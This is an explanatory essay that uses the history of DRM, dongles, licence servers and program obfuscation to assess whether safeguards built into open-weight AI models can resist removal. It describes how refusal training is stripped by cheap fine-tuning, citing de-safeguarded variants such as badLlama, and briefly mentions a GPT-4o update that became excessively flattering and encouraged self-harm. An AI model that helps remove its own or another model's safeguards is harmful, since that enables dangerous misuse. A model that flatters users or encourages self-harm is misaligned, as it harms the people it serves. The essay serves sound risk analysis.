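# Digital rights management and software copy protection as a precedent for tamper-resistant AI models

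## What copy protection and model safeguards share, and the argument from one to the other

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that limits what the holder of a digital copy can do with it. It grew out of copy protection, an older practice meant only to stop people from making or running unauthorised copies. Software companies began using copy protection widely around 1980, when cheap microcomputers created a mass market for programs, and the music and film industries pressed for DRM in the 1990s. People who wanted the programs, songs and films without the restrictions broke most of these protections.

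Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a related problem with models they publish for anyone to download and alter. They build in safeguards meant to keep a model from helping with dangerous tasks, such as making a biological weapon. Most people who hold a copy don't object to the safeguards, but a few want to remove them. If decades of copy protection failed against the people who held the copies, the safeguards may fail too. Whether that follows depends on how alike the two cases are, and in which respects.

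### A film, a key and a player

To sell a film online with DRM, the seller encrypts it so that it can be watched only with the right key, which is a long secret number. Anyone can copy the encrypted file, but the copy is useless without the key. The seller supplies the key in a separate licence. As Ross Anderson explains in *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, the licence encrypts the film's key under another key unique to the buyer and states what the buyer may do with the film. The buyer's player opens the licence, reads these terms, decrypts the film and shows it. The protection therefore depends on the player following the rules, such as stopping when a rental ends and never saving the decrypted film to disk.

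Encryption is good at keeping a film secret from outsiders, but to show the film, the buyer's own machine must at some moment hold both the key and the decrypted pictures. Only a program keeps the buyer from saving those pictures, and it runs on a computer the buyer owns. People have defeated such schemes in two ways. A crack is an altered copy with the protection removed or disabled. A bypass leaves the protected copy intact and gives the protection false information from outside.

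### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

The core of an AI model is its weights, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds to a prompt. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, uses that term rather than "open source" because most such releases leave out the training data and the software that produced the weights.

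Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further. This further training, called fine-tuning, usually takes far less data than the original training. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, give the example of an engineer who retrains a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes in his style. Developers use the same kind of training on harmful requests until the model reliably declines them. This changes how the model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* describes refusal as a thin layer of behaviour on top of whatever dangerous material the model has already learned.

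A company that runs a model on its own servers can also filter every prompt and answer, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can't enforce any of these measures on a downloaded copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider such filters worth releasing alongside a model but trivial for its holder to disable. The filter is a separate program that the holder doesn't have to run.

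Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, put the point formally. Call the model M, a user's input x, and a permission token from the owner p. The simplest way to lock the model is to wrap it in a check:

W(x, p) = M(x) if p is valid for x, and no output otherwise.

Even if the token is impossible to forge, a holder who can read the code can find where it branches, delete the check and recover M. A safeguard for an open-weight model therefore has to be built into the weights themselves, with no separable part that a holder could remove.

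Even a safeguard built into a model's weights is stored in numbers that the holder can change. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), researchers stripped the guardrails from a version of ChatGPT for less than a dollar through OpenAI's own customisation service, and open weights worsen the problem because any user can alter the safeguards built into them. Nobel and colleagues put the cost of removing after-the-fact guardrails at under $200, and mention "badLlama", a variant of Meta's Llama model that lacks the original's safeguards.

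### The argument in five premises

The inference from broken locks to removable safeguards runs through five premises:

1. The holder controls the copy and the machine it runs on.
2. One success can spread to everyone, because an altered file copies as easily as the original.
3. The maker cannot change copies that people already hold.
4. Someone will make the effort.
5. The protected thing is present in the copy.

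If all of these are true, people will remove the safeguards that developers embed in open-weight models.

Removal is possible because of two premises, that users control the machine and that the protected thing is on it. It happens because somebody is willing to do it. The premises about copying and permanence determine how much a single removal matters. If altered files could not be shared, or if the developer could replace them, one removal would have only a local effect.

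The premise about control is the easiest to accept. Anderson concludes from the software market that youngsters with debuggers, tools for following a program step by step, will always break a copy-protection scheme in the end unless some critical part of it stays where they cannot copy it, such as in a plug-in device or on the vendor's server. Games consoles and the iPhone instead run only code that carries an approved digital signature. An open-weight release can use neither defence, because the developer hands over the whole model to run on any sufficiently powerful computer.

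The history of software also supports the premise that unprotected copies spread. Anderson recalls that hobbyists raced to put unprotected versions of new programs online, and that even paying customers took them because they were easier to back up and often more reliable. Tse and colleagues expect the same to happen with models. Once one person has stripped the safeguards and shared the result, many others can use it without doing any of that work. They also note that, unlike films, the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and technical skill to run, which people don't get by downloading the altered file.

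On permanence, Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. After the company updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the model excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The developer of an open-weight model is worse off here than a film studio or broadcaster, because a person with a working set of weights needs nothing more from the developer, while film and television customers come back for next month's film or channel, which the company can put under new protection.

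The premise about effort is a claim about motive, so it needs evidence in each case. There was plenty for software, since many of the hobbyists Anderson describes removed protection for fun. For models, Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A user may also undo a model's safeguards without trying to, which has no counterpart in films. Tse and colleagues and Özcan and colleagues both point out that fine-tuning on harmless data for a harmless purpose can weaken refusals.

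The two cases could differ on the last premise, presence. A film file is useless without the film, but a language model might be perfectly useful without any knowledge of how to culture a pathogen, and developers have begun to filter such material out of training data so that the model never learns it. Withholding part of the software does not achieve the same thing. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, describes one attempt in *Structured Access* (2022). Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, without the final piece of code that produces text. The model could not produce any replies without that code, and users who found a substitute online had the complete chatbot, including its offensive replies.

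The conclusion is that people will remove the safeguards, but it doesn't specify how soon or with how much effort. Both matter, because a lock that holds for three years is more useful than one that holds for an afternoon, even if both are eventually broken. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so they aim only to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. Published findings differ on how near that target is. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reports safeguards far more robust than earlier ones, while the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that dozens of training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current methods. The sections below test each premise in turn, taking time and effort into account.

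### Three aims under one word

"Protection" can mean stopping people from copying something, stopping them from using it without permission, or stopping anyone from getting a harmful capability out of it. A scheme may do one of these without doing the others. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), on models stored in devices such as drones and heart monitors, distinguishes an attacker who copies a locked model, one who recovers usable weights from it, and one who only keeps sending it questions. A lock may stop the first attacker but not the other two.

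Machine-learning researchers who borrow the vocabulary of DRM are usually concerned with ownership. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends signing valuable weights so that their author can prove authorship, and cites a 2019 paper on "digital rights management of deep learning models" as an example. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) goes further and proposes a lock inside the model, so that a copy outside the owner's hardware stays useless without authorisation, which is close to what DRM does for a film.

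A safeguard on an open-weight model, unlike copy protection, is meant to block certain requests no matter who makes them. The developer wants people to copy and run the model, so there are no unauthorised users to exclude. A key can identify who has paid, but it can't distinguish a question about vaccines from one about weapons when both come from a legitimate holder of the same file.

An owner protecting revenue can also tolerate more failure than one preventing harm. Anderson observes that some piracy helped software companies, because people who liked an unlicensed program often bought it later or persuaded an employer to. In 1998, Bill Gates said that if computer users in China were going to steal software, he wanted them to steal Microsoft's. Model developers have no comparable reason to welcome misuse that helps someone build a biological weapon. Cheng and colleagues build this difference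 into their definitions. An owner who wants to earn money from a model can rely on penalties after the fact, such as a deposit that a cheating user forfeits, but preventing harmful output requires a check before the model computes anything. Copy protection may therefore have earned a games publisher many times what it cost and still be far too weak to prevent harmful output from a model.

### Who has drawn the comparison

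Few authors explicitly compare DRM with safeguards in model weights. More use a related analogy or argue for the conclusion directly. Nobel and colleagues compare open-weight models at length with open-source software, which has no copy protection to break. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander assumes that anyone can download a model trained not to hack and retrain it to hack, and does not mention the history of copy protection. Even Lawrence Lessig, the founder of Creative Commons and a former board member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Transformer that open weights create "a unique kind of risk", and compared them to a free bomb that nobody can necessarily defuse.

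Alec Muffett, who has worked with the Unix operating system since 1985, argues from history in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*. He compares attempts to control model weights to earlier efforts to control Unix source code, cryptography, and copied music and films, and he expects the new attempts to fail too. However, he is criticizing advice to AI companies on protecting secret weights from theft. He predicts that weights will get out, which open-weight developers already accept because they publish theirs. His prediction doesn't address whether a safeguard inside the weights will survive.

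The comparison has come up in US law in a narrower form. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law that protects DRM, forbids circumventing measures that control access to copyrighted works. In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt AI safety research from that ban. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, an official at the office, as saying the research was "not within the scope of 1201". According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the office also made clear that using prompts to get past a model's guardrails does not by itself break the law. Section 1201 covers access to a protected work, while a guardrail restricts the output of a system that the user may already be entitled to use.

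Shevlane comes closer to the technical comparison. For models that run on a user's own computer, he counts general anti-piracy methods among the relevant tools, including licence keys, distribution in compiled form and hardware that is hard to access. He calls protecting models this way "an uphill struggle" and recommends keeping them in the cloud. The software industry had already moved there for its own reasons. Anderson notes that copy protection stops being an issue once customers subscribe to a program on somebody else's server.

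Cheng and colleagues address the comparison most directly. They want models that people can run locally, but only with the owner's permission for each use. They liken such a model to a compiled program, which works for its user without revealing how, but they reject adapting existing software protection to it. Ordinary programs consist of discrete steps and branches, which a protector can multiply and tangle until an attacker can no longer follow them. A neural network is a continuous calculation in which a small change to the weights produces a small, measurable change in the output, and they argue that such calculations are hard to conceal by the usual methods. If they are right, defenders of models cannot simply reuse the techniques that delayed attacks on software, and the failure of those techniques is weaker evidence about defences designed for neural networks from the start.

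## Software locks: dongles, licence servers and checks that can be cut out

Ordinary commercial software is the simplest test of the premise that the holder controls both the copy and the machine it runs on. Doubts about locking it predate the mass market. When IBM began selling software separately from its computers in 1969, it considered tying programs to single machines and decided against it. Watts Humphrey, who worked at IBM at the time, recalled that such locks would have been "onerous to our best customers and not effective against clever thieves" (quoted in Smith, 2017, *Let's Lock Information Down*). IBM relied on the law and its customers' honesty instead.

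### Tying a program to its buyer

Many later vendors tried to protect their software anyway. On minicomputers, a program could read the processor's serial number and stop if it did not match. Other programs ran for a limited time and then needed a new code. In *Copyright and DRM*, Anderson describes a stock-control system from 1981 that displayed a fault number every few months and told the user to call technical support. The number was an encrypted form of the customer's licence number. If it matched the caller's company, the support desk gave out a password that kept the system running for a few more months. A customer who understood the scheme could easily have defeated it, but the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk, who simply called support. Such codes also gave vendors control over customers' access to their own data. In 1993 an English court convicted a software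 company director who had used one to enforce payment of a disputed invoice.

Early microcomputers had no processor serial numbers, so vendors needed something else unique to each buyer. Some supplied it in a dongle, a small device that plugs into the computer. The simplest dongles held only a serial number. With the most common kind, the program sent the dongle a number as a challenge, the dongle transformed it using a secret stored inside, and the program checked the response. Recording one exchange didn't help a copier if the next challenge was different. A few expensive dongles carried out part of the program's own computation.

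Other vendors relied on unusual disks. A program could mark part of the hard disk as damaged and store essential data there, because standard copying tools would skip that part. Other programs required the buyer to insert an original floppy disk that the vendor had formatted strangely or burned holes in with a laser. Disks protected with Vault Corporation's Prolok system had a physically damaged area that ordinary floppies lacked, as Hackaday's *PC Floppy Copy Protection* explains. A rival company, Quaid Software, sold a disk that bypassed this protection. According to the US Fifth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Vault Corp. v. Quaid Software, Ltd* (1988), Quaid's disk made the computer behave as if the original Prolok disk were in the drive. The program still ran its check but got a false result.

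A machine fingerprint needs no special disk or device. A product that Anderson worked on in 1989 recorded a computer's expansion cards, amount of memory and type of printer. If these changed too much, it prompted the user to phone a helpline. It had to allow small changes, because honest customers also upgrade their computers.

Licence servers, which appeared in 1988, did the job of a dongle for a whole company network. Tech Monitor reported that Apollo Computer would release one that March that let a fixed number of people use a program at once from anywhere on the network. FLEXlm became the dominant licence manager. The *FLEXlm End User Manual* dates its first version to 1988 and its first widely used version to February 1990. In *License Management*, Mirabella, a sales executive at the company that made FLEXlm, explains that these systems control how many people run a program but do not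 prevent copying. He adds that PC users rebelled against copy protection because it inconvenienced them and gave them nothing in return, while companies with Unix workstations asked for licence servers. With a licence server, a company could pay for the number of people using a program at one time, which was often far fewer than the number who had access to it.

### The check as a removable instruction

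Most of these schemes look for different evidence of a purchase and then do the same thing with it. In outline, the protected program contains something like this:

```
if licence_is_valid():
    run the program
else:
    show a message and stop
```

The test in the first line may read a damaged disk, query a dongle or contact a server, with strong encryption at every step, but it always returns a yes or a no, which determines what the computer does next. Someone who can edit the program can leave the test in place and change only the branch, so that both answers lead to the second line. A better dongle doesn't prevent this, because the altered program runs the same way whatever the dongle returns. The vendor can repeat the check in many places, but they can then make the same edit in each one.

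Liutkevicius, Vrubliauskas and Kazanavicius (2011), in *Assessment of Dongle-based Software Copy Protection Combined with Additional Protection Methods*, timed this kind of removal. They wrote a small test program, in three programming languages, that stayed locked unless it found a dongle with the right identification number. They tried to remove the check with widely available tools, then repeated the attempt with two extra defences, obfuscation and packing. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it works as before but is hard to understand. Packing compresses or encrypts the code until it runs.

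| Protection | C++ | C# | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dongle only | about 10 minutes | about 5 minutes | about 5 minutes |
| Dongle and obfuscation | not tested | about 3 and 8 minutes (two products) | about 7 minutes |
| Dongle and packing | about 15 minutes | not broken | not tested |

Obfuscation made little difference because calls to the dongle maker's software kept their published names. The attackers could search for those names and ignore the rest of the scrambled program. For the packed C++ version, they found an unpacking tool online. They could not unpack the C# version and attributed this to lacking the right tool, but they did not show that one existed.

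These times are probably too short for commercial software, because the program was tiny and the people attacking it had written it. Liutkevicius and colleagues themselves allow a few hours for extreme cases. Still, a columnist in the home computing magazine COMPUTE! wrote in 1986 that anyone willing to take the time could break virtually every copy-protection scheme within half an hour. Thales sells dongles, but its *License Dongles as Part of a Flexible Software Security Strategy* describes the original kind, which only proved that the dongle was there, as easy to break.

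### Moving part of the program out of reach

The position changes if the dongle does some of the work. Suppose an engineering program calculates its result in two stages. It first turns the user's input x into an intermediate value g(x), and then turns that into the final answer:

result = f(g(x))

The vendor can put g inside the dongle and leave only f on the customer's computer. If the holder deletes the call to the dongle, f has no input. There is no branch to change, because g was never on the computer. The holder has to rebuild g, either by extracting it from the chip or by working it out from its inputs and outputs.

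The protection is strong only if the part the vendor moved, g, is both necessary and hard to reproduce. If g receives only a few hundred different inputs, an attacker can record its answers and use the recording instead. If g is a textbook formula, a competent engineer can rewrite it. The protection on the DialoGPT chatbot failed in this way, because the code that Microsoft withheld was ordinary enough to replace.

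Liutkevicius and colleagues believed that dongles of this kind were very hard to break, but they left testing this for later work. A licence server that only counts users, however, is no more secure for being on another machine, because the holder can remove the code that requests permission from it. Anderson notes that removing this code became harder as programs grew, and that large companies lost interest in trying after vendors had sued a few of them. Licence servers therefore succeeded in large part because their customers were easy to sue and often wanted the system anyway.

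### Why vendors stopped locking mass-market software

In August 1986, BusinessWeek's *A Software Anti-Piracy Plan Gets the Heave-Ho* (1986) reported that a software trade association had dropped its call for a common copy-protection standard that would have given buyers a memory chip with each disk. The industry was moving away from copy protection. Later that month Ashton-Tate (1986), which made the dBASE database program, announced that it was removing copy protection from all its products.

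Anderson gives several reasons for the retreat, including the ease of breaking the locks. Protection was also a nuisance. Dongles interfered with each other, and disk schemes obstructed backups and sometimes prevented two vendors' programs from working on the same machine. The columnist in COMPUTE! pointed out that honest buyers had to insert a master disk every time they started some programs, while people with cracked copies did not.

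Locks also forced vendors to decide whether a licence belonged to the user or the machine, which many preferred to leave open. A user's licence should move to their next computer, while a machine's should stay with it when it was sold. Systems that could handle both were expensive. When computer viruses arrived, companies became stricter about what their staff installed, which reduced casual copying. Antivirus programs also tended to flag the unusual disk operations that copy protection relied on.

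The remaining reasons were commercial. Home users who copied a program often made little use of it and would have gone without it rather than pay, so vendors had little to gain from pursuing them. Some of those who liked the program bought it later. Software prices also fell, which gave people less reason to copy. A typical compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a working program, cost about $500 until Borland launched Turbo Pascal for $49.95 in 1983.

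This makes the software record weaker evidence than it first appears. Vendors gave up locks that people could break, but they might have kept many of them if the locks had annoyed fewer customers and led to fewer support calls. A developer trying to prevent a catastrophe would put up with more inconvenience than a company selling databases.

A continuing connection to the vendor replaced the locks. In Anderson's view, running a business on unlicensed software became crazy once Microsoft began issuing monthly security fixes in 2003. Vendors of personal software gave customers reasons to register online, such as updates or downloads, and could then spot large-scale counterfeiting from the registered serial numbers. From the early 2010s the industry moved to subscriptions for software that runs partly or wholly on the vendor's servers. Anderson had suggested in 2008 that this might be the ultimate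 copy protection, because customers can't buy the program, keep an old version or use it offline.

An online service extends the idea of a dongle that does part of the program's work. The vendor's computers may do nearly all of it, leaving the customer with little more than a screen and keyboard. A subscription alone does not give this protection, because if the complete program is on the customer's computer and only contacts the vendor once a month to confirm payment, the customer can remove that check.

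### Windows activation, 2025 and 2026

Microsoft Windows still has such a check. A large organisation can activate its computers through its own server, using Microsoft's Key Management Service. Each activation normally lasts 180 days, after which the computer has to contact the server again. Microsoft acknowledges that attackers have exploited this system with fake or cloned servers. A group called Massgrave distributes free tools for activating Windows without a licence, and one of its methods needed no server because it extended the activation period to January 2038.

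Neowin's *Microsoft axes popular free Windows 11/10 KMS activation hack* (2025) reports that a Windows update disabled this method in November 2025, although Microsoft's release notes did not mention the change. Massgrave dropped the method and directed users to two others that still worked. Maruccia, in *Hacker group releases updated tool to activate almost all modern Microsoft software*, had written that one of these bypassed Microsoft's protection entirely and that the company "doesn't seem to care".

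In mid-2026 Microsoft announced a stronger measure. A KMS server will have to prove to Microsoft that it is running on genuine, untampered hardware before it can activate anything. The proof comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in most new computers. This check becomes mandatory with the next long-term release of Windows Server. TechSpot's *Microsoft is using TPM chips to crack down on pirated Windows activations* (2026) suggests that the measure could end piracy through fake online servers, but notes that Massgrave has a method that does not depend on them. Claessens (2026), in *La fin annoncée des copies pirates de Windows 11 n'aura pas lieu*, stresses that the measure protects activation within organisations and will not switch off pirated copies on home PCs.

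The TPM makes a genuine server harder to imitate, but the check that accepts an activation still runs on a PC that Microsoft doesn't control. Microsoft has closed one way around activation and left others open, and it could close that one only because Windows computers keep installing its updates.

### Refusals as a removable layer

Like a licence check, refusal training leaves what it protects intact in the copy. Someone who removes a model's refusals does not have to teach it chemistry, just as someone who removes the check from a program does not have to write the program.

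The comparison is looser when it comes to how people remove the protection. A neural network produces a refusal through the same kind of arithmetic that it uses to produce a recipe or a poem, so there is no single instruction to find and delete. The holder can instead remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which changes the weights automatically, guided by examples of the desired answers. Cracking a program requires someone who can follow machine code, whereas a person with training examples and computing time can fine-tune a model without knowing which weights matter.

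Changing one branch in a program leaves the rest unchanged, but retraining a model to remove its refusals alters numbers that may also affect its other answers, so the model can become less useful. It may also still refuse some requests. Researchers therefore have to measure how completely the refusals have gone and what else the model has lost. A developer might try to exploit this by training the model so that its refusals are hard to remove without damaging the abilities an attacker wants. A developer can't do this with a licence check that has no part in the program's useful work.

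A dongle that performs part of a program's computation also has a counterpart for AI models. A developer could publish most of a model but keep some layers on a server, so that nobody could run the model without sending requests to it. If the missing layers were hard to rebuild, the developer could refuse dangerous requests, but the model would no longer be open-weight.

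## Whether a program can hide a secret from the person running it

Putting part of a program in a dongle or on a server works because the holder never receives that part. The alternative is to give the holder the whole program in a form they can run but not understand. Software companies have long tried to do this with obfuscation, mostly by shuffling the logic of the compiled code, and often to stop players from altering games. In *Obfuscation* (vitalik.eth, 2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, compares these methods to the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places, and notes that people regularly break this kind of obfuscation.

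Cryptographers wanted to know whether better protection was possible. If it was, someone could own the computer, copy the program and watch every step it took, and still be unable to find the key or the lock.

### Perfect hiding

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper they first presented in 2001, set out what an ideal obfuscator would do. It takes a program P and produces a new program O(P) that meets three conditions:

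- O(P) gives the same output as P on every input.
- O(P) is not unreasonably larger or slower than P. Its size and running time grow at most as a polynomial in those of P.
- O(P) is a "virtual black box". Anything that someone can efficiently work out from the code of O(P), they could also have worked out by sending inputs to P and reading the outputs.

Under the third condition, holding the program is no more revealing than using it through an online service. Formally, for every efficient attacker A who holds the code, there must be an efficient simulator S that can only query P, such that

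|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S(queries to P) = 1]| is negligible.

A answers a yes-or-no question about P, such as whether the first bit of its key is 1. "Negligible" means the gap shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the programs get larger.

Such an obfuscator would let people sell a program without revealing the secret it uses. Barak and colleagues imagine that Alice has discovered a fast way to factor large numbers. She could sell Bob a program that uses her method to break a particular encryption system without him learning how to factor. A film company could also put a decryption key inside a player without fear that the buyer would extract it.

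### The 2001 impossibility theorem

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet these conditions for every program. Their proof relies on the fact that someone who holds a program, unlike someone who can only query it, can give its code to another program as input.

Choose two secret random strings, a and b, each k bits long. The first program works like a password check:

C(x) = b if x = a, and 0 otherwise.

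Someone who can only query C has to guess a. If k is 128, there are more than 10³⁸ possibilities, so in practice every answer will be 0. The second program takes a program P as its input and tests how P responds to the password:

D(P) = 1 if P(a) = b, and 0 otherwise.

Querying D doesn't help either, because D returns 1 only for a program that turns a into b, and the user doesn't know a or b.

Someone who holds obfuscated copies of both programs can run D on C. Obfuscation must not change what a program does, so the obfuscated C still turns a into b, and D outputs 1. If someone had replaced C with a program that always outputs 0, D would output 0. The holder can therefore distinguish two cases that look the same to a person limited to queries.

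The last step combines C and D into one program, with an extra input bit that selects between them. The holder separates the two halves and feeds one to the other, so the program reveals the difference when it runs on its own code.

This simple version leaks only one bit, and it must be extended to cover programs with fixed-size inputs, because the obfuscated C may be too long for D to read. Barak and colleagues solved that problem and also constructed programs whose complete source code anyone can recover from any equivalent program, however scrambled, although queries alone reveal essentially nothing about the code. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, and even if the obfuscated program makes occasional mistakes. They also constructed encryption and signature schemes that are secure in ordinary use but whose keys anyone can extract from any program that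 runs them.

Under widely believed assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring, the theorem applies even to shallow circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are on, much like the simplest artificial neuron, so neural networks are not too simple for the theorem to apply.

The theorem rules out a universal tool that a vendor could apply to any program and then trust. This supports the premise that the holder is in control, but it doesn't settle whether a particular safeguard will survive. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and ordinary licence checks don't take programs as input. The password check C can be protected quite well when D isn't there to test it. The vendor stores only a hash of a, a scrambled value that is easy to check against but hard to reverse, and encrypts b using a as the key. If a is a long random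 password, reading the code doesn't reveal it, and deleting the check doesn't reveal b.

### A weaker guarantee

Barak and colleagues also suggested weaker goals, and one of them, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), became the centre of the field. It requires that if two programs C₀ and C₁ have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell iO(C₀) from iO(C₁).

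Although this definition doesn't mention secrets, an iO scheme hides as much as any program of the same size and function could, which is called "best-possible" obfuscation. Suppose P contains a secret and another program Q, of the same size, does the same job without exposing it. Anyone who has Q can make iO(Q), so iO(Q) can't reveal more than Q does. Since iO(P) is indistinguishable from iO(Q), it hides the secret too. If every program that does the job exposes the secret, the obfuscated one will as well. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) credits Goldwasser and Rothblum with proving in 2007 that iO and best-possible obfuscation are equivalent for efficient obfuscators.

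For years the difficulty was building it. Earlier constructions relied on new mathematical assumptions that their designers had introduced for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction based on problems that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. It requires strong versions of four assumptions:

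- Learning with errors (LWE): linear equations with a small random error in every answer look like random numbers to anyone without the solution.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN): the same is true when most answers are exact and a few have large errors.
- SXDH: in certain pairs of algebraic groups, someone who sees a generator g raised to the secret powers x and y cannot tell g raised to the power xy from a random element.
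- Simple pseudorandom generators: there is a way to stretch a short random seed into a longer random-looking string, with each output bit depending on only a constant number of seed bits.

Previous researchers had shown that iO would follow from three of these assumptions and one missing component, a generator whose output can be computed by very simple algebra from a partly public seed. Jain and colleagues built the missing component from LPN. They started with an ordinary generator G and hid its seed σ by publishing a matrix A and the vector

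b = sA + e + σ,

where s is secret and e is a list of errors that are mostly zero. Because so few entries of e are non-zero, a calculation that ignores them gets most of G's output right, and a short correction prepared in advance fixes the rest.

If the four assumptions hold, iO exists for every program that a reasonably sized circuit can represent. This doesn't contradict the 2001 theorem, because iO is a weaker guarantee than a virtual black box.

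### Obfuscation in practice by 2026

Nobody can yet use iO to protect a real program. In *Obfuscation (Part II)* (vitalik.eth, 2026), Buterin says the mainstream schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer scheme, described in *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025), needs far less computation. It replaces one slow stage with matrix multiplication, which the paper estimates makes that stage at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. A different stage now accounts for nearly all of the computation, and Buterin still considers the whole scheme infeasible. The scheme also depends on a new and less tested assumption, which gives up some of the confidence gained in 2020. The paper's summary, revised in June 2026, still describes iO as "far from practical".

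Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, has been building working versions of iO. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO* reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit could take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Four bits allow only 16 inputs, so a table with 16 rows could do the same job. The team's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, set a goal of 64-bit inputs for the third quarter of 2026 and called this the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". An input of 64 bits holds eight characters of plain text, which is shorter than almost any prompt to a language model, and the model may have hundreds of billions of weights.

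Security proofs also apply only to the scheme on paper, not to software that implements it. In *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty*, someone with no prior knowledge of iO recounts cracking an implementation that carried a cash prize.

Some researchers have given up on security proofs in the hope of gaining speed. In *Obfuscation (Part III)* (vitalik.eth, 2026), Buterin describes "local mixing", which adds junk to a circuit of logic gates and then repeatedly swaps small groups of gates for equivalent ones. Its security doesn't rest on any well-studied mathematical problem, so people would come to trust it only after years of failed attacks, as they did with modern hash functions. Its designers hope AI can shorten that wait. Buterin calls the approach "a wild and risky bet".

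Witness encryption, a tool related to iO, may be closer to practical use. It locks a message so that anyone who can prove a stated fact can open it. Torpey (2026), in *Stanford Professor's Crypto Research Could Make Bitcoin More Anonymous*, reports on a November 2026 paper that presents a form practical enough for an ordinary laptop. Witness encryption is weaker than iO because it hides only a message, not the workings of a program, so it wouldn't protect a model that people need to run.

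### Keys hidden in running code

Companies selling DRM and mobile payments needed something sooner. A film player has to use a decryption key, and on a device without a secure chip, the key has to be somewhere in the software. White-box cryptography is meant to hide the key from an attacker who can see and alter every step of the calculation.

The first designs, from 2003, turned a standard cipher into a network of lookup tables. They mixed the key into the tables and scrambled each table with a secret encoding that cancelled out later in the calculation. A single table revealed nothing about the key, but attackers who studied several together broke the first two designs in 2004. In 2016 researchers took a technique for recovering keys from a chip's power consumption and adapted it to software, where it broke most existing designs automatically.

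Since 2017, researchers have tested such designs in public contests called WhibOx. Designers submit source code containing a key they chose, and anyone may download it and try to extract the key. WhibOx (2019), the organisers' page for the second contest, explains that industry interest was growing while secure designs remained hard to produce, and that some companies had turned to secret, home-made methods.

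| Contest | Hidden key | Entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES encryption key | 94 | Attackers broke all of them; the strongest lasted 28 days |
| 2019 | AES encryption key | 27 | Three survived the contest; attackers broke them after 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA signing key | 97 | Attackers broke all of them within two days |
| 2024 | ECDSA signing key | 47 | Attackers broke all of them; the strongest lasted almost five days |

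Most entries were much weaker than the strongest. In 2017, 86% lasted less than a day. In 2021, one team broke 92 of the 97 entries (WhibOx, 2021), and its members later worked with the winning designers on a paper. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* concludes that protecting this kind of key remains an open problem. In 2024, the leading attackers, most of them from Germany's federal information security office, broke 46 of the 47 entries (WhibOx, 2024). The rules barred them from attacking their own work. Prizes for designers and attackers totaled $2,000, so money probably wasn't the attackers' main motive.

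In some respects, the contests were harder on designers than the market is. According to WhibOx's closing slides (2019), that year's programs could be at most 20 megabytes and had to run within a second. Entrants handed over source code, while a company ships compiled code and can replace it later. Attackers also knew which cipher was used and only had to find the key. Even so, nobody has published a white-box version of a standard cipher that has stayed unbroken. A pirate may not even need the key, because a copy of the whole program will decrypt films just as well.

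### An attacker who wants a different model

Most of this work concerns people trying to learn something from a program, but someone attacking an open-weight model usually wants to change its behaviour. The model's refusals aren't secret, since anyone can see them by asking a dangerous question, and the developer has published the weights. An attacker can remove the refusals by fine-tuning without understanding the weights at all, just as the 2016 attack extracted keys without much understanding of the designs. Making the weights even harder to interpret than they already are would therefore do little to protect a safeguard.

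A practical form of iO would help more, because it would hide the model's workings and leave the holder with little to fine-tune. Cheng and colleagues prove that if iO exists for a class of models, an owner could release a model from that class that works properly only with a valid permission token for each input. iO might also protect knowledge that a model refuses to share. Suppose a model M contains the knowledge needed to make a weapon but always refuses to explain it, and that a model N of the same size could give exactly the same answers and refusals without containing that knowledge. An obfuscated M would then reveal no more than N does, so the holder couldn't extract the knowledge. But nobody has shown that such an N exists for any real model, and if any prompt could get M to explain how to make the weapon, the two models would not behave identically.

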